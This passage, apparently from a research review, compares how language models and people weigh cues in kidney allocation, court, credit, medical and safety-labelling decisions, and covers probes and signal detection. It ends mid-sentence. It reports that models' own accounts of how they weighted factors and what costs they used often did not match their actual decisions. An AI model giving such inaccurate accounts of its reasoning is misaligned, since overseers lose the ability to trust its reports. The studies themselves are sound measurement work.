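Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest significant differences, but this doesn't show that it was the most consistent. It had the largest error on hotels, so its answers may have been too noisy for the tests to detect many of the discrepancies.

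The models were predicting a described user's preferences, not reporting their own. Ford and colleagues used only one wording for each type of question and collected no human answers. People's stated prices are also known to depend on how a question is framed, so the study doesn't show that models contradict themselves more than people do. But its results do mean that a developer should ask the model and the people the same type of question, because otherwise an effect of the question could look like a difference in values.

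### An attempt to measure noise and values separately

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, tried to distinguish weak preferences from noise using ratings, where the scale provides a unit. They analysed reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, in 2024. Each review scored a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. People, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each supplied about 27,800 reviews of the same papers.

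For each type of reviewer, they estimated a function that turns the three criterion scores into an overall score. They assumed only that a higher criterion score never lowers the overall score. The method pulls the function towards a straight weighted sum, but only as far as this improves its predictions on reviews it hasn't seen. The researchers then calculated two measures:

- *Irreducible error* is the smallest average squared error that any such function could achieve on the reviews.
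- *Preference misalignment* is the average squared difference between a model's function and the human one, over the criterion scores that people gave.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | 0.32 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Preference misalignment | 0.97 | 5.16 | – |

The square roots give a typical difference from the human function of about 1 point for GPT-4o and 2.3 points for Llama. Kitch and Shah interpret irreducible error as a measure of how consistent each type of reviewer is. By that measure, GPT-4o is far more consistent than people, and Llama is about as consistent as they are.

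The method does have an advantage over linear regression, because it doesn't count thresholds or interactions between criteria as noise. These effects can be large. In the 2026 ICLR reviews, Kitch and Shah found that an extra point on one criterion added about 0.4 to the overall score when the other criteria were weak, but about 1.2 when they were strong.

But irreducible error can include more than noise. The three criterion scores have only 64 possible combinations, so irreducible error mostly measures how much the overall score varies among reviews with the same combination. The human reviews came from many people, and Kitch and Shah explicitly include differences of opinion between reviewers in the noise term. A stable reaction to anything outside the three criteria would also add to irreducible error, and the data contain no repeated reviews that could separate these effects from noise.

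The models' figures have a more serious problem. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) created the AI reviews for *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* to test software that detects AI-written text. They prompted the model to support a recommendation taken from a human review of the same paper, so the overall score was not the model's free judgment. GPT-4o's low error may show only that it consistently chose criterion scores to suit the verdict it was given.

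This also affects the measure of preference misalignment. Yu and colleagues found that the models gave higher criterion scores than people did for the same recommendation, and Llama's scores for presentation were especially high. If a model gives high criterion scores to a paper it has been told to reject, its function will link high criterion scores to a low overall score. Some of Llama's misalignment may therefore reflect generous scoring under instructions rather than different priorities. Even a constant difference in severity would increase measured misalignment, because the measure squares the whole gap between the two functions.

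## What did studies of kidney allocation, court rulings and credit decisions find?

Several studies have compared language models with people or institutions on decisions such as who should get a kidney, whether a trial was fair and who is a good credit risk. Each case can be reduced to a short list of cues. Most studies found that the models' choices differed considerably from the human ones. Few measured both how much weight the models gave each cue and how consistent they were, so it takes some work to tell which differences come from noise.

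### Choosing between two kidney patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 14 choices that people had faced in an earlier study. Each choice was between two patients who could differ in age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependent children. In nine of the 14 pairs, the patients differed in only one of these. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose between the patients in every pair 60 times, at a temperature of 1.

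Most people favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, and the models nearly always made the same choice. Most people also favoured the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer.

A second experiment used eight patient profiles, one for each combination of young or old, light or heavy drinker, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The models and 289 people compared all 28 pairs. They agreed on the top two profiles and the bottom two, but in ordering the middle four, people put age first, while many of the models put drinking first. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred light drinkers regardless of age or health, and both DeepSeek models preferred younger patients regardless of everything else. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the profiles as people did. So a model can agree with people about each factor separately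 and still weigh the factors differently when they conflict.

However, these priorities depended partly on the set-up. The models could originally see their earlier choices in the same conversation. When the researchers put each pair in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. When the choice was between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever was labelled "Patient A". In the experiment with 14 pairs, changing the order of the pairs reversed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference in six of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences stayed the same through every change of format.

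In a test of other temperatures, six models reversed nearly unanimous preferences in the same two pairs at both 0 and 2, switching to the heavier drinker in one pair. Temperature probably didn't cause the reversals, since they appeared at both extremes but not in between. The researchers may have accidentally presented those two pairs differently.

Dickerson and colleagues also tested models on the easy and controversial pairs of patients from the study by Boerstler and colleagues. The models matched people on the easy pairs, but on several controversial ones most models chose the patient most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. This disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because people split almost evenly on some of these pairs. If the split is 53% to 47%, a model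 that always chooses the less popular patient still agrees with 47% of people's answers.

### What the spread of answers measures

In the experiment with 14 pairs, 17.31% of people's answers went against the human majority. The figures for eight of the models instead count answers that went against the model's own most common choice, and they ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They therefore don't show how often the models sided with the human majority. In the three pairs that differed only in dependents, Claude chose the patient with fewer dependents in 65%, 82% and 92% of its runs, contrary to most people. These choices alone made up about 17% of Claude's answers across all 14 pairs.

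The figures aren't comparable as measures of spread either, because the human figure combines many people's answers, while each model's figure comes from one judge. People who disagree could produce the 17% even if each were perfectly consistent. The fair comparison for one model is one person who judges the same pair repeatedly. In the repeated kidney sessions, individuals rarely changed their answers to easy pairs, so people can be about as steady as these models when the choice is clear. A panel of different models would also show more spread than any one of them, because the nine models disagreed about dependents and about whether age or drinking comes first.

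Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that many users would consult the same deployed model, so its answers should reflect the range of human judgment. That is a reasonable goal for a system meant to represent a population, but it has no bearing on whether the model is more decisive than a typical person.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Dickerson and colleagues also repeated the 14 pairs with a third option, "Flip a coin". People used it in most of the pairs, but the models rarely did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though much less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with options such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference.

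Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found the opposite with 12 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each case had two patients who were identical, including in their medical prospects, except that one had a history of drinking, drug use or smoking. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without that history, and most of the rest chose to decide at random. The models chose to decide at random 82.6% of the time. This fell to 64% when the question was asked alone in a fresh conversation, so the earlier conversation accounted for only part of the preference.

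Models are therefore not generally reluctant to leave a choice to chance. The models in the first study could base their choice on age, drinking or dependents, while those in the second could base it only on blame. The models and the people held the patient about equally responsible for the behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But on a 7-point scale, the models rated their agreement that deciding on that basis would be unfair at 5.6, compared with 3.9 for people.

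The models also gave more weight than people to whether the patient could have known the risk. On the same 7-point scale, their average rating of the patient's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.07 when the patient knew the risk to 2.08 when the patient had no easy way to find out. People's averages differed by at most 0.41 between conditions. Hosseini and colleagues ran each model ten times per condition, and the median model gave its most common rating in 63–84% of runs, depending on the question. Averaging over runs and models removes most of this noise, and noise could hardly produce such a large shift in one direction.

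### Training a model on people's choices

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, is one way to make it weigh factors more like people do. Dickerson and colleagues tried this with data from 132 people, who had each judged 40 randomly generated pairs of kidney patients. They fine-tuned four small open models on each person's first 30 choices and tested them on the last ten.

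| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% |

The models' preferences changed along with their accuracy, and they chose lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents more often than before, as the people did. But a decision tree, a simple statistical method that splits cases on one cue at a time, reached 78% accuracy on the same data, so the language models' other knowledge gave them no advantage.

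Fine-tuning on everyone's choices teaches a model a single policy. When two people disagree about the same pair, the model can't predict both answers unless its input identifies whose choice it is predicting. In a separate test, a small neural network fitted to 20 choices from each person predicted that person's other 20 correctly 82% of the time. Eight language models given the same 20 choices in their prompts were correct 51–64% of the time, and most did little or no better than without the examples. The choices contained enough information to learn an individual's policy, but these models, all from 2024 and 2025, mostly failed to learn it from the prompt.

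When the training data included coin flips, the fine-tuned models learned to flip coins, but not in the same cases as people. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Part of this failure may be unavoidable. If people flip coins in close cases and are inconsistent about which cases are close, no model could predict exactly when they will flip.

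### Comparing models with a court

Weller and Barkett compared weights directly with a method they call the Contextualized Alignment Lens Model. It fits one logistic regression to an institution's past decisions and another to a language model's decisions on the same cases, using the same cues. Both regressions include a ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero to limit overfitting. The main score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights.

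The first study used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on whether a country had violated the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes/no cues about matters such as delay, legal counsel and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten models, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, then decided the cases from these coded profiles.

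The models varied widely in their similarity to the court. GPT-5.4-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.82 and 0.84, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, Gemma 4 and Minimax M2.7 between 0.59 and 0.75. Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored close to zero, and GPT-5.4-nano scored −0.21. Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini, which ranked first, had also coded the cues. Any advantage this gave it was probably small, because every model received the same profiles and it scored only 0.002 higher than Grok.

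The top scores are better than they look, because the court's own weights are uncertain. The court's regression had an AUC of 0.71. *AUC* is the chance that a fitted policy ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The court read the full cases, and the 45 cues capture only part of what it considered. With 1,000 cases and this AUC, the earlier approximation for overfitting implies that even a model with exactly the court's policy would score only about 0.9.

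Similarity also correlated with accuracy at 0.85 across the ten models and three versions of the prompt. This is reassuring but expected, since accuracy here means matching the court's decisions, and a model that weighs the cues as the court does should match more of them.

### Comparing models with a bank

The second study used a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, each described by 20 cues and labelled a good or bad credit risk. Weller and Barkett treat the labels as the bank's decisions. They compared five models with the bank on 600 applicants, half labelled good and half bad. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of each model's approved applicants whom the bank had labelled good.

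| | Similarity to the bank | AUC of the model's own decisions | Applicants approved | Accuracy | Approvals the bank also labelled good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 9% | 54% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 6% | 53% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 0.93 | 68% | 48% | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 0.94 | 38% | 49% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.25 | 0.94 | 51% | 44% | 44% |

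The cues predicted the models' decisions better than the bank's, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.94 compared with 0.78. In lens model terms, this looks like high consistency and low policy similarity. The models seem to have applied different policies from the bank's, rather than applying the bank's policy inconsistently.

### Could noise explain the credit results?

Weller and Barkett report no repeated runs, so the models' noise can't be measured directly. But noise makes decisions harder to predict, so a high AUC limits how much noise there can be. If a decision depends on a hidden score plus normally distributed noise, and about half the applicants pass, GPT-5.4-nano's AUC of 0.94 corresponds to a linear consistency (R) of about 0.91, and noise accounts for at most 18% of the variance. Under the same assumptions, the bank's AUC corresponds to an R of about 0.59.

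The bank's lower R doesn't explain the disagreement either. If GPT-5.4-nano had exactly the bank's linear policy and the residuals were unrelated, the lens model equation gives an expected correlation of 1 × 0.91 × 0.59, or about 0.54. The model would then match the bank on about 68% of the applicants, but it matched on only 44%, which is significantly worse than tossing a coin. GPT-5.4-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast also agreed with the bank far less often than they would have if they shared its policy.

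This comparison doesn't use the fitted weights, so errors in the weights can't explain its result. Such errors do lower cosine similarity, but with 600 applicants and about 50 independent weights to estimate, they would reduce a perfect similarity to roughly 0.9, not to zero.

The two near-constant models, DeepSeek and Claude, approved only 33 and 55 of the 600 applicants. On a balanced set, a model that rejects nearly everyone will score close to 50% whatever its weights, and DeepSeek couldn't have scored above 55.5%. But the bank had labelled about 70% of the applicants these two models approved as good, which is unlikely to be luck. Much of their disagreement with the bank therefore came from severity, and a more lenient threshold might have raised their accuracy. Their near-zero similarity is weak evidence of a different policy, because a regression can't estimate dozens of weights precisely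 from 33 or 55 approvals.

For three of the five models, a different policy is by far the best explanation of the disagreement. But a different policy may reflect mistaken beliefs about credit rather than different values. For example, a model could reasonably treat an alarming-sounding cue as a bad sign even if it happened to go with good labels at this bank. The interpretation also depends on what the labels record. If they show which borrowers repaid, the "bank's weights" are the weights that best predict repayment, and the models' low similarity to them means the models predicted repayment badly.

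### Telling a model the institution's weights

Weller and Barkett also tried giving the models the institution's weights before each case, in a prompt that described cues with large weights as strong indicators and others as moderate or weak. The table gives cosine similarities for the three models whose results they report in full for both institutions.

| | Court, before | Court, after | Bank, before | Bank, after |
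|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | 0.70 | −0.25 | −0.06 |

The two models that initially differed most from the court improved greatly. Their low initial scores probably came from weighing factors differently from the court, because models that had been deciding mostly at random would also have had to become much more consistent to improve that much. Repeated runs would show whether this explanation is right.

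All five models moved towards the bank's weights, but none reached a similarity above 0.21. They did respond to the ordinary cues. On a measure of how large each cue's weight is relative to the others, checking-account status rose from 0.18 to 0.35 on average, loan duration from 0.06 to 0.18 and loan amount from 0.08 to 0.16. This measure ignores direction, so a model could give a cue the right amount of weight but count it in the wrong direction. That may be one reason overall similarity hardly improved.

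The models did not adopt the bank's weights on two protected attributes. The bank's relative weight was 0.16 for personal status and sex, and 0.13 for being a foreign worker. The models' average weight for personal status and sex stayed at 0.07–0.08. Their average for being a foreign worker fell from 0.11 to about 0.05, although the prompt described a policy that used that attribute.

Weller and Barkett suggest that safety training may have taught the models not to use such attributes, or that the models can't adopt any arbitrary policy. The models' response to the ordinary cues is evidence that they aren't completely unable to do so, but the low overall similarity means they might be partly unable. Researchers could test this further by giving the models an invented policy that assigns the protected attributes' weights to harmless cues. If the models adopted those weights, the resistance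 would be specific to the protected attributes.

In a third version of the prompt, the researchers told each model how its weights had differed from the institution's and asked it to correct itself. The results were erratic. On the court cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose to 0.70, but Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.84 to 0.50. In the credit study, when told that it approved fewer applicants than the bank's historical 70%, Grok raised its approval rate from 38% to 99.5%.

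The models' own accounts of how they weighted factors were not a reliable guide to the weights fitted to their decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases. The factor's fitted relative weight was 0.15 before the model was given the bank's policy, slightly more than the bank's own weight, and 0.03 afterwards. The label is badly misleading for the decisions made with the policy, and less so for the earlier ones.

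### Studies that measure both consistency and weights

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) provide much of what the credit study lacks. They wrote 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. In one, a doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient go. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025, judged each case ten times, and 25 US physicians judged each case once.

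The models were very consistent. When the researchers reran the original cases on three models, only 3% of the decisions changed. Rewording the value-laden sentences changed fewer than 9%, while reversing their ethical content changed 23%. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians.

Chandak and colleagues noted whether each recommendation promoted or violated each of four values: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. They fitted a logit model to each physician's and model's choices and converted the coefficients into priorities that add up to 100%. Autonomy's priority was 43.7% for the physicians' pooled choices, but only 6–13% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Across all four values, these four models were further from the pooled physician profile than 95% of individual physicians were. The other eight models were not.

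The conversion into percentages keeps the noise scale built into logit coefficients, so a more consistent judge will seem to have more extreme priorities. For example, coefficients of 0.3 for autonomy and 0.1 for each of the other values become a 42% priority for autonomy. If the same judge were half as noisy, the coefficients would double and the priority would rise to 61%. Noise can't reverse the order of two values, though, so it is unlikely to explain why four models gave autonomy such a low priority when the physicians gave it a high one.

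The finding that the other eight models resemble physicians is less secure. Each physician gave only 50 single answers, so the individual profiles are noisy, which widens the range that counts as normal. The profiles also depend on how the researchers classified the recommendations. Eight other physicians who reclassified the recommendations agreed with each other only 59% of the time. With the new classifications, the models' order by distance from the physicians stayed much the same, but only six of the 12 kept the same top value.

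*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) also measured consistency and weights, for hotel recommendations. On average, models gave their most common answer in 81–100% of five repeated runs. The weights changed little when the prompt wording changed. Across nine prompt templates, the standard deviation of each feature's effect on the chance of a recommendation was at most 1.5 percentage points.

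However, a model can answer the same case consistently without following a simple set of weights. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), models chose which of two households should have priority, and the researchers scored whether each choice favoured the more vulnerable household or the better predicted outcome. Some models favoured vulnerability in some pairs and predicted outcome in others, but they chose consistently when the same pair was repeated.

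## Does the model read the case differently or weigh it differently?

A model that misses signs of hostile intent can look as if it gives intent little weight. Suppose a person's harm rating rises by 0.8 for each extra point of intent and a model's rises by only 0.2. Telling the model to take intent more seriously might help if it gives intent little weight, but would do little if it fails to detect the hostility.

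### Two ways to get a low weight

The fitted weight is the product of two numbers:

fitted weight = a × b

Here a is how much the rater's own reading of the cue changes when the recorded cue rises by a point, and b is how much the judgment changes when that reading rises by a point. A weight of 0.2 could be 1 × 0.2, for a model that reads intent correctly but gives it little importance, or 0.25 × 0.8, for a model that gives intent as much importance as the person does but detects only a quarter of the hostility. Both models would give identical ratings, so collecting more ratings wouldn't distinguish them, just as more choices can't separate a weak preference from a noisy chooser.

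In practice, a model is more likely to recognise a cue in some texts and miss it in others. If it recognises hostility only when users state it outright, which they do in a quarter of the texts, its average weight will again be about 0.2. Repeated ratings won't reveal the problem, because the model will miss the same veiled threats each time. Running separate regressions on the explicit and veiled texts would reveal it, because the weight would be 0.8 for the explicit texts and zero for the veiled ones.

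### Learning a safety policy from labels

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces a form of policy capturing for people and models that label texts as safe or unsafe. Each of its Annotator Policy Models predicts one annotator's labels from the concepts in a text. The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out safety-relevant words and phrases from a public dataset, then merged similar ones until 483 concepts remained, such as "ammunition". Software that compares meanings then marked about ten of these concepts in each text.

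The researchers fitted two kinds of policy: a logistic regression with no negative weights, and a list of rules such as "unsafe if concepts A and B are both present". Both treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it. For five language models from 2024 and 2025, the regressions correctly predicted 73–82% of the labels on new texts.

To check whether the method finds real differences, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when labelling as "Alice", and to treat drugs as safe when labelling as "Bob". The policy fitted to Alice's labels relied on drug concepts and not on weapons, and Bob's did the reverse.

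They also tested the policies by taking texts that a model had labelled unsafe and having GPT-4o remove or change the concepts that were responsible according to the fitted policy. The policy's prediction matched the annotator's new label on most of the edited texts. This is better evidence than a correlation, because an annotator that changes its label after an edit must have responded to something the edit changed. But GPT-4o sometimes only added a disclaimer, for example that the description was fictional, so the edits didn't always change the intended concept.

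Oesterling and colleagues argue that differences between fitted policies reflect how annotators weigh concepts, because the same software detects the concepts for everyone. However, the software detects only whether a concept is in the text, not whether the annotator noticed it. An annotator who didn't recognise the names of weapons would have nearly the same fitted policy as Alice, who recognised them but had instructions to ignore them. The researchers acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why.

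Their analysis of human labels illustrates this. In an existing dataset, 123 people each judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe in 350 conversations. Some people consistently labelled a conversation unsafe when the user behaved badly, even if the chatbot responded well. The researchers classify this as misunderstanding the task, because the instructions asked only about the chatbot. Other people objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the researchers attribute to an ambiguous safety policy. They reached both explanations by comparing the fitted rules with the instructions. But someone in the first group could have understood the instructions and still thought that a friendly reply to a hostile user was unsafe.

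### Spotting and weighting moral features

A more direct method is to ask raters which features matter before asking how much they matter. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave short moral scenarios to people and to six language models. Each respondent listed the morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and named any further information that would help. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 other people compared pairs of responses and chose the better one on each task.

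On 12 published scenarios, four of the models did better than people at spotting features and three did better at weighting them. The researchers then prepared 12 new scenarios with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. On these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than people at spotting features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting them.

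The differences were modest. According to the fitted results, an assessor would prefer Claude's list of features to the human one about 41% of the time on the new scenarios, and GPT-4o's about 58% of the time on the published ones. The researchers had chosen the best of several human responses for the comparison, so a model could lose to it and still do as well as a typical person.

The study scores spotting and weighting separately, but the weighting score depends partly on spotting. Respondents weighted the features they had listed themselves, so anyone who missed the crucial feature couldn't give it the right weight. Claude's disadvantage was almost the same on both tasks (0.35 and 0.34 on the log-odds scale), and Gemini's also differed little between them (0.21 and 0.17). We would expect this if poor spotting had caused the poor weighting. Kilov and colleagues suggest that future studies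 give every respondent the same inputs at each stage. A shared list of features would remove most of the effect of spotting from the weighting scores.

All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and irrelevant material seems to affect newer ones less. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models on 1,000 scenarios with and without irrelevant details, unrelated stories or old chat histories. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the overall meaning of the list stayed similar. The study doesn't show that these models would identify subtler features, because the researchers favoured scenarios with the most clearly moral vocabulary, while the 2025 study had removed such language. A list could also lose an important feature and keep much the same overall meaning.

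Changes in what a model reads can also look like changes in its priorities. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) gave nine models moral stories in English or Chinese and separately varied the language they reasoned in. On posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, changing only the story's language reversed 12–28% of verdicts, and changing only the reasoning language reversed 12–32%. The reasoning language affected how severe the models' judgments were overall and how much weight they gave to harm, while the story's language affected the weight they gave to purity, authority and equality. Translation may have altered what some stories implied, so these shifts in weight don't necessarily mean the models had different values in the two languages.

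### Sensitivity and criterion

With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine what happens between the text and the answer. *Represented but misread*, by Jochen Laubrock, distinguishes the *encoding* of the text's cues as an internal state from the *readout* of that state as an answer. Laubrock tested this distinction mainly on whether a person or an AI had written a German text, a question with a known answer.

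Laubrock used *linear probes* to study encoding. A model processes text as lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a classifier trained to predict some property of the text from a weighted sum of those numbers. If the probe works on texts that weren't in its training data, the activations must contain information about the property.

Laubrock measured the answers using signal detection theory, which separates two things that a simple accuracy score combines. *Sensitivity*, or d′, is how well a judge's answers distinguish AI texts from human ones. The *criterion*, c, is how much evidence the judge needs before answering "AI". If H is the share of AI texts that the judge calls AI, and F is the share of human texts that the judge calls AI, then

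d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A judge who says "AI" for 84% of AI texts and 50% of human texts has a d′ of about 1 and a criterion of about −0.5. A second judge, who says "AI" for 50% of AI texts and 16% of human texts, also has a d′ of about 1 but a criterion of about +0.5. The two judges distinguish the texts equally well, but the second needs more evidence to say "AI".

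In a pilot study, four commercial models judged whether short chat messages came from a human or an AI, and none identified more than 16% of the AI messages. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini missed them for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings put the messages in roughly the right order (AUC 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt), so much of its problem was a high criterion for calling a message AI. GPT-5.4-mini tended to treat the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones (AUC 0.20 to 0.34, where guessing would give 0.50), and moving its criterion couldn't have fixed that.

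Sometimes most of a model's error comes from its criterion, the cutoff it uses to choose between "yes" and "no". *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested models on judging whether answers were valid. The gap between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the answers well, but the cutoff was in the wrong place. Moving it raised accuracy from 50% to 81% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 85% to 94% in one with 8 billion.

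### Information that the answers did not use

Laubrock's main study used six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for larger ones. It compared each model before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Many of the models gave nearly every text the same answer, so Laubrock calculated d′ from how strongly they favored "AI" over "human" for each text.

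The probes distinguished AI texts from human ones well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chats, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' answers were often near or below chance. After post-training, for example, Qwen3 8B's answers had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper articles.

An analysis of the chats suggests why. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although the human messages contained more long words and adjectives than the AI ones. In four of the models, G, which measures how well the weights they used matched the weights that best predicted authorship, ranged from −0.49 to −0.61. The negative values indicate that these models used useful cues in the wrong direction.

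Across the six models, post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34, with declines in 14 of 18 comparisons, but raised it on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes could tell true negated statements from false ones perfectly both before and after post-training. The models' answers initially made little use of this information, but post-training raised d′ from 0.80 to 3.10 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54 in Apertus, the highest value the test could show. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged these statements perfectly before post-training.

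Post-training changed how OLMo 2 encoded negated statements, as well as the readout. Laubrock copied internal states from the post-trained model into the original version as that version processed a negated statement. Copying only the states for the statement's words, at one layer, produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same procedure produced at most 23%.

"Represented" also has a weak meaning here, because a simple classifier based on word frequencies distinguished the chats at least as well as the probes did. A successful probe may therefore show only that the activations reflect the relevant words, not that the model has drawn any conclusion from them or would use it.

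### What this implies about values

Whether an AI wrote a text is a matter of fact, so a model that gets it backwards has made a mistake rather than expressed a different value. Harm ratings can't be checked against a correct answer in the same way. A researcher could still train a probe to detect a cue such as hostile intent in the model's activations. If the probe succeeds but intent has little effect on the model's ratings, the model probably encodes intent but gives it little weight. That could mean either that the model treats intent as unimportant or that its training never linked intent to questions about harm.

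Laubrock's training experiment shows that such links can be accidental. Adding 1,994 correctly labelled news articles to a set of training conversations raised OLMo 2's d′ on the newspaper articles from −0.06 to 2.18. It also lowered d′ on the chats from 0.04 to −0.58, because the signs of AI writing in news were misleading in chats. Probes still detected authorship in the chats about as well as before. The model weighed the signs differently because it applied what it had learned about news to chats, and a model could come to underweight intent in the same way.

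### Shared values, different beliefs

Even if two raters notice the same cues and hold the same values, they may disagree because they have different beliefs about the facts. Suppose a person and a model both think that allowing a reply that leads to harm is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If p is the probability that the reply will lead to harm, blocking is better when

9 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

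so both should block any reply with a probability above 10%. The user has made a vague threat. The person thinks there is a 5% chance that the user will act on the reply, and the model thinks there is a 20% chance, so the person allows it and the model blocks it. Over many cases like this, a regression would give the model a larger weight for threats, although the two would make the same decisions if they agreed on the probabilities.

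The decisions alone can't show whether the raters differ in their beliefs or in how bad they consider each mistake. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured beliefs separately from decisions. They gave patient descriptions to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. In one conversation, each model stated the probability that the patient had a condition, such as diabetes or heart disease. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

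The researchers then used a logit model to find the losses for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explained the decisions, given the stated probabilities. Only the ratios between these losses are meaningful, because the noise scale is unknown.

A simplified example without noise shows how to work out the weight a model gives each kind of error. Suppose the model rules out a disease when its estimated probability of the disease is below 7.5%, diagnoses it above 70%, and defers in between. At 70%, where the model switches from deferring to diagnosing, deferring must count as exactly as bad as a 30% chance of a false positive, or 0.3 times as bad as a false positive. At 7.5%, deferring must count as exactly as bad as a 7.5% chance of a false negative, so a false negative must count as 0.3/0.075, or 4, times as bad as a false positive.

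Yamin and colleagues also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often the models' decisions matched the best choice under their stated costs and under the fitted costs.

| | Stated costs | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The stated costs predicted the models' decisions poorly, as stated weights did in the credit study. But the comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time on some tasks. A deferral cost near zero fits that behaviour well, but we can learn little from it about how the model would trade false positives against false negatives.

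Separating beliefs from costs was harder than the method assumes. Putting an accurate probability in the prompt should have changed only the model's belief, but predictions based on that assumption had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements in the decisions. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers let the fitted costs change too. With a probability in the prompt, the models behaved as if the cost of deferring had risen, even when the probability was their own earlier estimate.

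This may be partly due to how the researchers defined deferral. They asked whether the model *could* make a decision about the patient and counted "no" as deferring. A model might answer "no" because the description contains too little information, without considering the consequences of waiting. Adding a probability would then make it more willing to decide, even if its priorities stayed the same.

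Random error in the stated probabilities has little effect on the fitted costs. Averaging five probability estimates per case changed the main cost ratios by less than 2%. A consistent gap between the stated probabilities and those the model acts on would be more serious. If the stated probability is 20% but the model acts as if it were 40%, the method will overestimate how much weight the model gives to avoiding false negatives.

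### A sequence of tests

A developer can use these ideas to find out why a model's weight for intent is 0.2 when the human panel's is 0.8:

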